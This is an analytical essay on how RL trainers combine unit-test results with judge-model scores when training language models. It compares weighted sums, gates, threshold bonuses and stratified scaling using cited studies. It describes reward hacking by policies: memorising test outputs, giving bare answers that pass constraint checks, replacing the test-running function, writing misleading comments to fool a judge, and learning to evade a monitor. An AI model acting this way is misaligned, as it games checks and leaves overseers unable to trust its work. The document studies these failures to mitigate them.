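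The salesperson knows both standards and can aim for them, while a policy has to find answers that meet both by sampling. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics and rewarded only answers that were both correct and shorter than 200 tokens. Long correct solutions earned nothing, but short guesses were occasionally right, and the model learned to give bare guesses of about 9 tokens. With four attempts per problem, it solved 14%, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone.

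### What training changes

A distorted metric calls for a small bonus because the employer pays for misdirected effort through the base salary. A policy has no salary and no other job to go to. Halving every reward in a GRPO group leaves the advantages unchanged because the standard deviation halves too. The closest counterpart to a small bonus is a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model.

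In the made-up example, each unit of effort is harder than the one before, so the policy divides its effort between real work and special-casing. Training doesn't have this constraint. The policy produces whole answers, and the algorithm keeps raising the probability of whichever kind gets more reward, so a small difference in reward can eventually lead one kind of answer to replace the rest.

Li and colleagues prove this for a simple case with a main reward, such as correctness, and an easier one, such as brevity. One kind of answer always earns the easy reward, while another aims for the main reward and sometimes misses. If the rule gives equal credit for either reward, the first kind has an average lead of

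(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one reward − credit for none)

where η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards and ρ is the chance that an answer aiming for the main reward succeeds in the remaining cases. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the lead is only 9% of the credit, but GRPO still converges on the easy kind of answer from any starting point. The proof replaces random sampling with its average effect and leaves out the penalty for drift, so real training may be less extreme.

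Their experiments support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues gave correctness and brevity equal weight, the small model again produced guesses of about 9 tokens and solved 14% of problems. The extra rewards in these experiments were simple rules about length, sign or speed, so the results are evidence about how rewards combine, not about how judges behave.

Giving the judge a small weight offers limited protection, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group and divides them by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.9 and the judge 0.1, none of eight programs passes the tests, and the judge approves two. Those two receive a reward of 0.1 and the others receive 0. After the division, the advantages are the same as if the two programs had passed the tests. A judge weight of 0.001 would give the same result. Dr. GRPO avoids this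 because it leaves out the division.

Li and colleagues tried these weights with a deliberately flawed extra reward for negative final answers. The small model gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4% of problems. A larger model trained with the same weights solved 62%, close to the 63% it reached when rewarded only for correctness. In their analysis, a gate that withholds the extra reward from incorrect answers reverses the outcome of the proof.

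Another difference is that the policy can make the judge's errors larger or smaller, because the judge reads text the policy wrote, including comments and explanations. In the workplace model, the worker can exploit the supervisor's errors but did not create them. The policy can also change the covariance c. If special-cased programs start to include comments describing an algorithm that isn't there, the same programs pass the tests and mislead the judge, and an estimate of c from before training no longer applies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

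Workers in the economic model know in advance how easy the metric is to move, whereas a policy learns this by trial and error. With 16 rollouts per question, as DeepSeek used, a trick that appears once in 10,000 rollouts would appear about 16 times over 10,000 questions. If the trick earns a high reward, training makes it more likely each time it appears. Testing a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may not reveal this risk, because the errors that matter may involve answers that the policy almost never gave before training.

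Unlike employers, trainers can discard a policy with bad habits and start again from an earlier copy. Li and colleagues use this to decide which reward to trust. They train a separate copy on each reward for 300 steps, measure how far each copy moves from the original model, then restart from the original and prioritize the reward that caused the least movement. This method selected correctness in all their experiments, but they acknowledge that a small shift does not guarantee a trustworthy reward.

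### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

Several papers apply contract theory directly to reward hacking, though most don't consider a program and a judge model together. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't say what should happen in every situation. People leave contracts incomplete because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting is costly, and because courts cannot verify some facts. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. The paper argues for this comparison and proposes a research agenda, but it doesn't prove a theorem. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the idea as underexplored for language models.

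Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. A larger bonus for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do best with a small bonus or none. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on test scores.

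They suggest that a self-driving car's strong reward for speed could overwhelm a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers. By the same reasoning, a heavy weight on unit tests could overwhelm a judge's score for readability. They add that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. Leaving out unit tests would be risky for code, because nothing else would check the judge's scores.

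Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that the workplace models leave out the norms that fill gaps in a contract. A person paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because of law, custom and conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They conjecture that any robust solution will need a source of norms outside the reward function. A judge with a written rubric could supply some of those norms, but only for the behaviour it can see.

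Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's idea to trained models. They assume that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, effort is limited, and the policy responds at least partly to the evaluation. From these assumptions, they prove that the policy puts too little effort into the dimensions that nobody scores.

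For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, and the payoff from each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The reward covers only the first, at its true value, and the policy weights the reward and the designer's real goals equally. The policy then spends 80% of its effort on the first dimension instead of the ideal 50%, and total value falls by about 5%. Adding a judge for the second dimension could correct this, but the theorem applies again if any other valuable dimension remains unscored.

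Wang and Huang's proof assumes that every dimension has some value, so it explains why a policy neglects readability but not why it puts effort into worthless special-casing of tests. They also propose an index for predicting distortion, which divides the weight that drives the policy by the weight the designer would want. According to the paper, a scored dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. That doesn't follow when effort is limited, because where effort goes depends on how the dimension compares with the others. If the reward in the example values the first dimension at 0.9 instead of 1, the index is 0.95, but 78% of the policy's effort still goes there.

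Their second theorem concerns models that use tools. If every pair of tools adds a way for work to go right or wrong, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 create at least 210. As tools are added, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This assumes that each dimension needs its own minimum spending, although one judge reading a whole transcript might cover many. Wang and Huang reply that a judge that returns a single score compresses those dimensions into one number.

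Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask what reward a designer should choose, knowing how the model will respond. They assume a penalty for moving away from the original model, so rewards equal to the user's true values are not always best. In their example, the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. The model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time when the rewards equal those values, and 69% when they are exaggerated to 0 and 3. The exaggeration raises the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

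Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards have a fixed upper limit, the best rule gives the maximum to every answer whose value is above a threshold and nothing to the rest. For each prompt, the threshold is the average value of the adjusted model's answers. This gives some support to turning a judge's score into a yes-or-no verdict with a separate threshold for each prompt. But they tested the idea by steering models as they generated answers, not by training them. The theorem also assumes that the designer already knows what each answer is worth to the user, whereas a trainer combines tests with a judge because that value is unknown.

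## Rules for combining a test result with a judge's score

Researchers have proposed several formulas for combining a test result and a judge's score into one reward. Four of them lead to clearly different training: a weighted sum, a gate, a threshold bonus and stratified scaling.

In the formulas below, T is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and J is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The example uses four answers to the median task.

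- **A** sorts the list and handles both odd and even lengths. It passes, and the judge gives it 0.9.
- **B** recognises the three test lists and prints memorised outputs. It passes, and the judge gives it 0.3.
- **C** fails, but the judge gives it 0.9. It could be the correct program that prints 2.0 instead of 2, or the program that never sorts while its comments claim otherwise.
- **D** crashes. It fails, and the judge gives it 0.2.

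A trainer would want to reward A but not B or D. Whether C deserves a reward depends on which program it is, and the trainer can't tell that from the test result T and the judge's score J.

### Weighted sum

r = wT + (1 − w)J

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the tests count. At w = 0.5, the rewards are 0.95 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.10 for D. The judge's score counts equally for passing and failing answers, so a high score can make up for a failed test. C outranks B once w falls below 0.375. At w = 0.25, C gets 0.675 and B gets 0.475. More generally, a failing answer outranks a passing one if the judge scores it higher by more than w/(1 − w), which cannot happen when w is 0.5 or more.

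If C is the program that prints 2.0, a low w corrects two errors in the test results. If C is the program with false comments, a low w favours an answer that hacks the judge over one that hacks the tests.

The weights also mean little unless T and J have similar ranges, and raw reward-model scores can be much larger than 1. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a mathematics reward model whose average score rose above 30 in some runs that trained on it alone. With raw scores and w = 0.9, an answer that fails the test would get a higher combined score than one that passes if its judge score were more than 9 points higher. Tao and colleagues tried test weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all three did worse than their own method, but they do not say whether they rescaled the reward model's scores first.

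### Gate

r = T × J

The gate gives 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. Like the contract that pays a salesperson only for both meeting the sales target and getting a good rating, it requires a good result on both measures. An answer that fails the test gets 0 whatever the judge's score, so the program with false comments gets 0. The correct program that prints 2.0 also gets 0, the same as the program that crashes.

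The product also lets the judge cancel a pass. If the judge wrongly gives 0 to a correct but terse program, that program earns 0, the same as D. A milder gate, r = T(1 + J), keeps the reward for passing and adds the judge's score, which gives 1.9, 1.3, 0 and 0. The terse program then earns 1, but B's reward also rises from one third of A's to about two thirds.

Multiplication causes another problem if the judge's scores can be negative, as a reward model's often are. A passing answer with a score of −2 would earn −2, less than the 0 a failing answer earns. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a similar problem with multiplying a reward-model score by a factor that shrinks as answers grow too long. This would move a negative score closer to zero and so reward long answers, so the paper reverses the adjustment for negative scores.

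### Threshold bonus

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. To discourage responses that met the constraints without answering the request, they added a reward model's score, S, to the verifiable reward, V, using this rule:

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α
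- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α
- F = V if V ≤ 0

F is the final reward and α is the threshold, which was set at 7, around the reward model's mean score over a large set of responses.

With V = T and a threshold of 0.5, the four programs earn 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. As with the gate, the judge's score has no effect on failing answers. Among passing answers, the reward depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the reward, so training does less to reinforce answers that exploit the judge's preferences. But a tiny difference in score at the threshold changes the reward by 1.5, which is more than the tests alone give for passing.

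The judge has no influence when all the passing answers in a group are on the same side of the threshold. If all of them score too low, they earn 0.5 and the failing answers earn 0, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from rewards of 1 and 0. With a single threshold for all prompts, this is likely on prompts where the reward model scores every answer low. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* uses the same formula with a separate threshold for each prompt. A threshold based on a much larger model's answers worked better than one based on a reference answer or on the policy's own answers before reinforcement learning, but it could still be too high for every answer the policy produces.

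Partial credit causes a different problem. For prompts with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues compute V as

V = Σ (reward for constraint i × multiplier i × weight i)

If each of five constraints adds 1 to V, then the judge's verdict, worth 1.5, counts as much as one and a half constraints. But *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* defines the basic reward as the share of constraints satisfied, so each of the five adds only 0.2. Combined with the threshold bonus, that definition can reverse the order of the answers:

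| Constraints satisfied | Judge's score above threshold | Judge's score below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| One of five | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A well-written response that satisfies only one of five constraints earns more than a poor one that satisfies all five. A poor response that satisfies one constraint earns less than a response that satisfies none. Both results occur because satisfying one constraint is enough to meet the condition V > 0. The trainer could avoid them by counting the judge's score only when a response satisfies every constraint.

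*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* proposes a smaller bonus that needs no judge. The method, CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the original model to calculate ℓ, the average log-probability of the response's tokens given the request without its constraints. It compares ℓ with the values for two of the original model's own responses, one written with the constraints (ℓ₀) and one without them (ℓ₁). When ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁, as the method expects, the reward is

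- V if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- V + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and V > 0
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and the 0.1 bonus cannot make up for missing one. The upper limit is there because repetitive text can have a very high probability without being a good answer. A judge's score could also have a ceiling, since an implausibly high score may be a sign of hacking.

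### Stratified scaling

Tao and colleagues call their method HERO. It compares an answer's reward-model score only with the scores of answers that had the same test result. For each prompt, HERO separates the passing answers from the failing ones and rescales the scores in each set to a narrow band:

- failing: r = −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min)
- passing: r = 1 − β + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min)

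Here s is the reward model's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the same set. The formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The half-widths α and β (this α is not a threshold) were both 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and 0.1 for harder or mixed collections.

At a half-width of 0.05, the four programs receive rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. Every passing answer receives a higher reward than every failing one as long as α + β is below 1. The method needs neither a shared scale nor a threshold, so it suits reward models whose scores are comparable only within a prompt.

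But the rescaling discards the size of the differences between the judge's scores. A and B would earn 1.05 and 0.95 whether the judge gave them 0.90 and 0.89 or their actual scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The special-casing program therefore earns only 0.1 less than the honest one. Because the band is so narrow, the judge's score can't override the test results even when the judge is right.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight:

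weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄)))

σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, and σ̄ is its running average across prompts. The weight therefore rises from w_min towards w_max as the scores spread out, and k sets how steeply. The paper gives two sets of values. In the main text, w_min is 0.5, w_max is 2 and k is 5, so a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix lists 0.4, 3 and 6, which would make it 1.7. The aim is to learn more from prompts whose answers differ in quality. However, erratic scoring also raises σ, so a prompt may get extra weight because the reward model is unreliable on it.

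### How each rule changes the policy

The table shows the GRPO advantages when A, B, C and D form one group.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.36 | −0.28 | −1.42 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.25 | +1.30 | −0.29 | +0.42 | −1.43 |
| Gate, T × J | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Threshold bonus | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
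| Stratified scaling, half-width 0.05 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

The rules differ most on B. Stratified scaling increases the likelihood of special-casing almost as much as the tests alone do, while the threshold bonus slightly reduces it. The gate leaves it unchanged because B's reward of 0.3 happens to equal the group's average.

B's advantage also depends on the other three answers in the group. If they were all like A, the gate would give B −1.73. If they were all like D, B would get +1.73 under every rule in the table, because it passes the tests and the judge scores it higher than a program that crashes. A low judge score can't discourage special-casing if the policy produces nothing better for that prompt.

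### When every answer fails

Suppose a group consists of two answers like C and two like D. The gate and the threshold bonus give all four a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

Stratified scaling gives the two C answers 0.05 and the two D answers −0.05. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the update to full size however narrow the band is, as it does with a small judge weight in a weighted sum. The advantages become +1 for the C answers and −1 for the D answers, as if the C answers had passed the tests. Without the division, they would be ±0.05, a tenth of the ±0.5 that the tests alone would give a group with two passes and two failures.

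Such groups are common on hard prompts. If the policy passes 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no passing answer. Tao and colleagues designed HERO to learn from these groups, and a judge that recognises a near miss or an unusual format can help. But if the C answers are programs with false comments, training makes false comments more likely, and no test result in the group counteracts this effect.

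When every answer in a group fails, the reward model has to rank failing answers against one another, and the evidence on its ranking ability doesn't settle how well it does this. Tao and colleagues tested a different task, measuring how often the reward model scored a passing answer above a failing one for the same prompt. In the rollouts from one training step, the median across groups was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but about 14% of groups were close to chance.

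It is unclear whether HERO's own training restored these updates to full size. Tao and colleagues used GRPO but do not state whether they divided by the standard deviation. The division would cancel the prompt weight, because the weight multiplies both the rewards in a group and their standard deviation by the same number. Yet they report better results with the weighting than without it. In the conference version of the paper, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also recommend wider bands for data with many all-pass or all-fail groups, to create more variation within each group. With the division, the width would make no difference in those groups. Both points suggest that they left the division out, although they may have applied the weight after it, or the gains may have another cause. In the runs with the smaller of their two models, they also used no penalty for drifting from the reference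 model, so those runs lacked that restraint on the judge's influence.

Under the gate and stratified scaling, the judge's scores alone also determine the update when every answer in a group passes the test. Under the threshold bonus, such a group gives no signal unless its scores fall on both sides of the threshold. As the policy improves and more groups pass completely, the judge gains influence even under a rule that lets it grade only passing answers.

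### The cost of a gate with a strict checker

A gate works best when the tests rarely reject correct answers. Tao and colleagues measured how often correct answers are rejected on 250 mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, with one response to each from three language models.

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based checker (math_reward) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
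| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify as adapted in the training library verl | 68.4% | 0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

With the basic checker, a gate would assign zero reward to about 90% of the correct answers, however highly the judge scored them. If half of the policy's answers are correct and the errors are independent, about 65% of groups of eight would contain no passing answer, compared with about 4% under the best rule-based checker. In practice, errors often affect every answer to a prompt with an awkward format, which makes it more common for a whole group to fail.

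In mixed groups, a wrongly rejected answer misses its reward, and the algorithm also makes it less likely. If C is the correct program that prints 2.0, its advantage is −0.82 under the gate. Stratified scaling raises C's advantage only slightly, from −1 under the tests alone to −0.90. At this width, HERO can make a wrongly rejected answer more likely only when few or no other answers in the group pass. Tao and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that an unreliable checker can put answers in the wrong set and weaken the method.

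The policy can avoid some rejections of correct answers by learning which format the checker accepts. For example, it can learn to print 2 instead of 2.0, which makes the answer no worse. It can't avoid rejections that depend on unpredictable details of the reference answer. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the correct answer consists of two lists of numbers, and the Math-Verify library rejected a response that gave them in the opposite order from the reference. OpenAI's o3 accepted that response, but it also accepted one that gave only some of the required solutions.

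Requiring a judge's approval as well makes the rule stricter. If the best rule-based checker and the reward model with a threshold of 1 made independent errors, together they would accept only about 63% of correct answers. Some trainers loosen the rule instead, by asking a model to re-examine answers that the checker rejected. If that model rated C as the judge did, C would get full credit, whether it was the correct program or the one with false comments.

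### What published training reports use

Few published reports on production models describe scoring the same answer with both a test and a judge model. In training DeepSeek-R1 and Step 3.5 Flash, for instance, tests scored some tasks and judge models scored others, which mostly avoided the need for a rule to combine the two.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* is an exception. T-Tech trained separate copies of its model for general requests, instruction following and calling software functions, then merged the three. Only the instruction-following copy combined constraint checks with a judge, using the threshold bonus. T-Tech chose this bonus after also trying a stronger drift penalty, a length penalty, and a penalty based on a prompted judge's score from 1 to 10. The merged model handles 116 million requests a month, about half the traffic on the company's platform.

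Research papers use a wider range of rules. Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the threshold bonus that T-Tech adapted. *VerIF*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues, combines code checks with verification by a large reasoning model, also for instruction following. According to Tao and colleagues, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) adds correctness signals and preference scores directly. Tao and colleagues tested HERO only on mathematics, where accurate checkers are available, and do not claim that it works for open-ended tasks.

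## When answers pass the tests and a judge objects

A user might ask a model for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A program can check for repeated words, but not whether anyone could cook from the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues, who give this example, found that models trained on such checks tend to put the constraint ahead of the request. This case is the closest to the economists' model, because the policy has learned to raise a metric without doing the task, and an assessor who reads the answer may object.

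The harm is greatest on open-ended requests. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on constraint checks. Its score on IFBench, their test of unfamiliar constraints, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its score on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2.

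### Full marks for an empty answer

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* scores every IFBench response twice. Code checks whether it satisfies the constraints, and a language model rates from 1 to 10 how well it answers the request. One request came with the constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the check. Three judge models gave this answer an average score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the request without the constraint.

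To see what the checks do during training, the researchers trained five configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage, and Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts and rewarded the share of constraints satisfied. On average across the five, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

One test prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, with a string of punctuation marks in place of bullet points. Before training, the model wrote a sentence about each form but left out the marks. After training, it put the marks in front of the four names but defined none of them. The answer now passed the check, but its quality rating fell from 5 to 1.

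Such trade-offs explain only part of the decline. Answers that failed the check before training and passed it afterwards lost 2.05 points of quality on average, but answers that passed both times, where compliance could not improve, also lost 1.26. The largest losses came on constraints about individual words, which had been hardest for the models. Compliance also rose most on those constraints, and the answers became much shorter.

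The quality ratings in these comparisons come from one judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prompt asks about depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so it may mark answers down just for being short. But three other benchmarks with their own rubrics gave similar results. Together they produce nine scores for each of the five configurations, and training on the checks alone improved only 14 of those 45 scores.

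### What a judge's bonus restored

In two of the configurations, the researchers added a threshold bonus of 0.1 from a judge. The judge was the policy before this training in one configuration and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the other. The table compares both with CALIF, which uses no judge.

| Added to the checks | Tülu 3 8B, constraints met (%) | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, constraints met (%) | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, quality |
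|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |

Training with the judge produced better answers than CALIF in three of the four comparisons, but it led to fewer satisfied constraints in all four. The quality scores give the judges an advantage, because the judges scored rollouts during training with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, later used to grade quality.

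ComplexBench, one of the three rubric benchmarks, is a fairer test because it has its own scoring questions. It also has results for the same two models after training on the checks alone. Its "utility" score covers whether answers are useful and factual, and its "format" score covers layout and length, which is close to what the training checks reward.

| Reward | Tülu 3 8B, utility | Tülu 3 8B, format | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, utility | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, format |
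|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 58.89 | 51.43 | 63.27 | 57.72 |
| Checks alone | 49.99 | 55.35 | 62.60 | 63.07 |
| Checks and self-judge | 57.69 | 51.05 | 61.90 | 55.28 |
| Checks and stronger judge | 55.73 | 51.12 | 62.94 | 56.04 |
| CALIF | 58.60 | 55.10 | 63.16 | 58.81 |

For Tülu, the checks alone lowered utility by 8.9 points. Adding the self-judge restored 7.7 of those points and adding the stronger judge restored 5.7, the correction the workplace model predicts. But both judges also eliminated the gain in format. For Qwen3-4B, the checks had hardly lowered utility, so a judge had little to correct, and adding one still eliminated the gain in format. Adding the stronger judge beat the checks alone on eight of the nine rubric scores for Tülu and six for Qwen3-4B. Adding the self-judge did so on six and four, respectively.

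The judges' bonus of 0.1 is small compared with the swing of 1.5 in the threshold bonus that Pyatkin and colleagues used, and no run gave the judge more weight. But when every answer to a prompt satisfies the same constraints, even a small bonus determines the direction of the update.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) had already argued that mixing reward-model scores into verifiable rewards trades instruction following against general ability without removing the cause of the hacking. It proposes using a language model more narrowly, to check whether a response serves the intent of the request, along with "trip wires" that detect hacking. The Tülu results fit the claim about a tradeoff, since using judges there restored usefulness but reduced compliance.

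### Rewarding answers the original model might have given

CALIF's bonus for probable answers rests on Bayes' rule, by which the most probable answer y to a request x with constraints c is the one that maximises

p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The checks measure the first factor, which is the chance that the answer satisfies the constraints. They don't measure the second, which is the probability of the same answer as a reply to the request alone. Four bare names are an improbable reply to a request for definitions, so the second factor is low for that answer.

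In one example, a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Qwen3-1.7B originally wrote about ten sentences on the subject. After training on the checks alone, it wrote one, followed by a sentence that repeated the instruction. Under the original model, given the request alone, the average log-probability per token was −1.25 for the first answer and −5.05 for the second, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 29% and about 0.6%.

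The simplest correction would be to reward more probable answers. The researchers tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus of up to 0.1, and the policy learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct token pairs fell from 71% to 18%. The answers became more probable than the original model's but scored lower for quality than answers from training with the checks alone.

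CALIF therefore applies its bonus only when the log-probability is between a lower and an upper limit. The next table includes versions with one of these limits removed.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and uncapped likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
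| Band without its upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Band without its lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| Full band (CALIF) | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, empty answers also earn the bonus, and training produces the same policy as the checks alone would. The upper limit keeps answers from gradually becoming more predictable.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, a gain less than half as large as the one from the checks alone. Quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Some of the shortfall in constraint satisfaction doesn't matter, because many of the extra passes from the checks alone were answers like the list of four names. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two kinds of answer directly, CALIF won 78% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

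The same experiments test a stronger penalty for drift, the closest counterpart to the small bonus that economists recommend for a distorted metric. At the highest penalty the researchers tried, quality returned to its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality, so adding a second measure helped more here than optimizing the first one less strongly.

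CALIF assumes that the original model answers the request well. Its band protects the model's existing quality but does little to improve it. Likelihood also does not separate fluent correct answers from fluent wrong ones, though a judge with enough knowledge might.

### A company's attempt to fix the same problem

T-Tech got empty answers while training the model described in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. Errors in following instructions and formats accounted for 37.9% of the failures in its corporate traffic, so T-Tech trained the model on 26,000 examples with checkable constraints. The average reward rose quickly while the average response got shorter. In one case, the system instruction required an acrostic on the word "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model printed the seven letters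 on seven lines and did not give the number.

The company compared its corrections on an 8-billion-parameter model and adopted the last one. The figures below show the share of constraints satisfied on a Russian test of instruction following.

| Correction added to the checks | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Penalty from a prompted judge | 0.764 |
| Length penalty | 0.794 |
| Reward model, threshold from a reference answer | 0.791 |
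| Reward model, threshold from the policy before this training | 0.793 |
| Reward model, threshold from a much larger model | 0.802 |

The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.786 on the same test. The prompted judge therefore erased any gain from the checks, and a simple length penalty did as well as two of the three reward-model versions. But the test counts only satisfied constraints, which were never the problem, so it doesn't show which correction made the answers most useful. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the checks alone.

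Results from the full-size, 32-billion-parameter model provide some evidence on usefulness. In the copy trained with the chosen correction, constraint satisfaction rose from 0.787 to 0.827. Its score for general Russian requests rose from 92.45 to 94.88, while its score for the company's own requests fell from 66.00 to 64.34. Answers like the acrostic would presumably have made both of these request scores much lower.

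T-Tech saw no such collapse in the copy it trained to call software functions, although that reward had a similar gap. When the right response was ordinary text, any text without a function call earned full reward. The company says this is because an empty reply had no advantage there. With constraints such as the acrostic, a short answer passes the check more easily than a full one. A judge is therefore needed to cover a gap in the tests mainly when a worthless answer passes more easily than a good one.

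### When the code replaces its own tests

A program can also pass by replacing the function that runs the tests, if the environment lets it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems in an environment that deliberately included this flaw. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The model learned to exploit the flaw without being told about it or trained to look for one.

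The obvious use of a judge is to flag hacks. Earlier experiments in the same environment, with three training runs per setting, either gave flagged answers a penalty equal to the reward for passing or discarded them so that they had no effect on the update. The penalty kept hacking low, even though only about half of the judge's verdicts were right during training. The judge caught most hacks but also flagged a lot of legitimate code. When training discarded flagged answers instead, two of the three runs ended up hacking.

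Discarding the answers that the judge flags removes the hacks it catches, so only the hacks it missed still influence the policy, and those receive full reward. These updates can reinforce hacking but never discourage it. A penalty discourages hacking by training the policy against the hacks the judge catches. But when the judge wrongly flags honest code, a penalty does more damage than discarding because it discourages that code too. With equally accurate judges, the models trained with a penalty solved slightly fewer problems.

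Three runs turned out to be too few to rely on. Wong and colleagues ran every setting ten times and for twice as many steps, and most runs with a judge's penalty still ended in hacking. The models finished only slightly better at programming than before training, and far behind a model trained without the flaw. The change of judge may account for part of the difference. The earlier judge's prompt listed typical ways of tampering with tests, while the later judge, Qwen3 235B, had only a general description of reward hacking.

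A little arithmetic shows how accurate the judge has to be. Let R be the share of hacks it catches, F the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, and s the share of honest attempts that pass. With a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

- hacking: 3.5 − 3R
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3F

For a monitor that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and a policy that solves 35% of problems, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work 1.25. These match the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Honest work pays better whenever

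R − F > 1 − s

At a solve rate of 35%, the left side of the inequality has to exceed 0.65. A monitor with 90% accuracy gives 0.8, which is enough, but one with 70% accuracy gives only 0.4. In that case the reward is 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work.

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so what matters is the solve rate on that prompt. On a problem the policy never solves, s is zero, and hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt if the monitor makes any errors. This may be why Wong and colleagues saw less hacking when they mixed easier problems into the training set. A larger penalty would also help. With the 90% monitor, a penalty above 3.75 makes hacking the worse choice even on unsolvable problems. But Wong and colleagues also found that heavy or frequent penalties encourage the policy to evade the monitor, because the monitor then supplies most of the reward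 signal.

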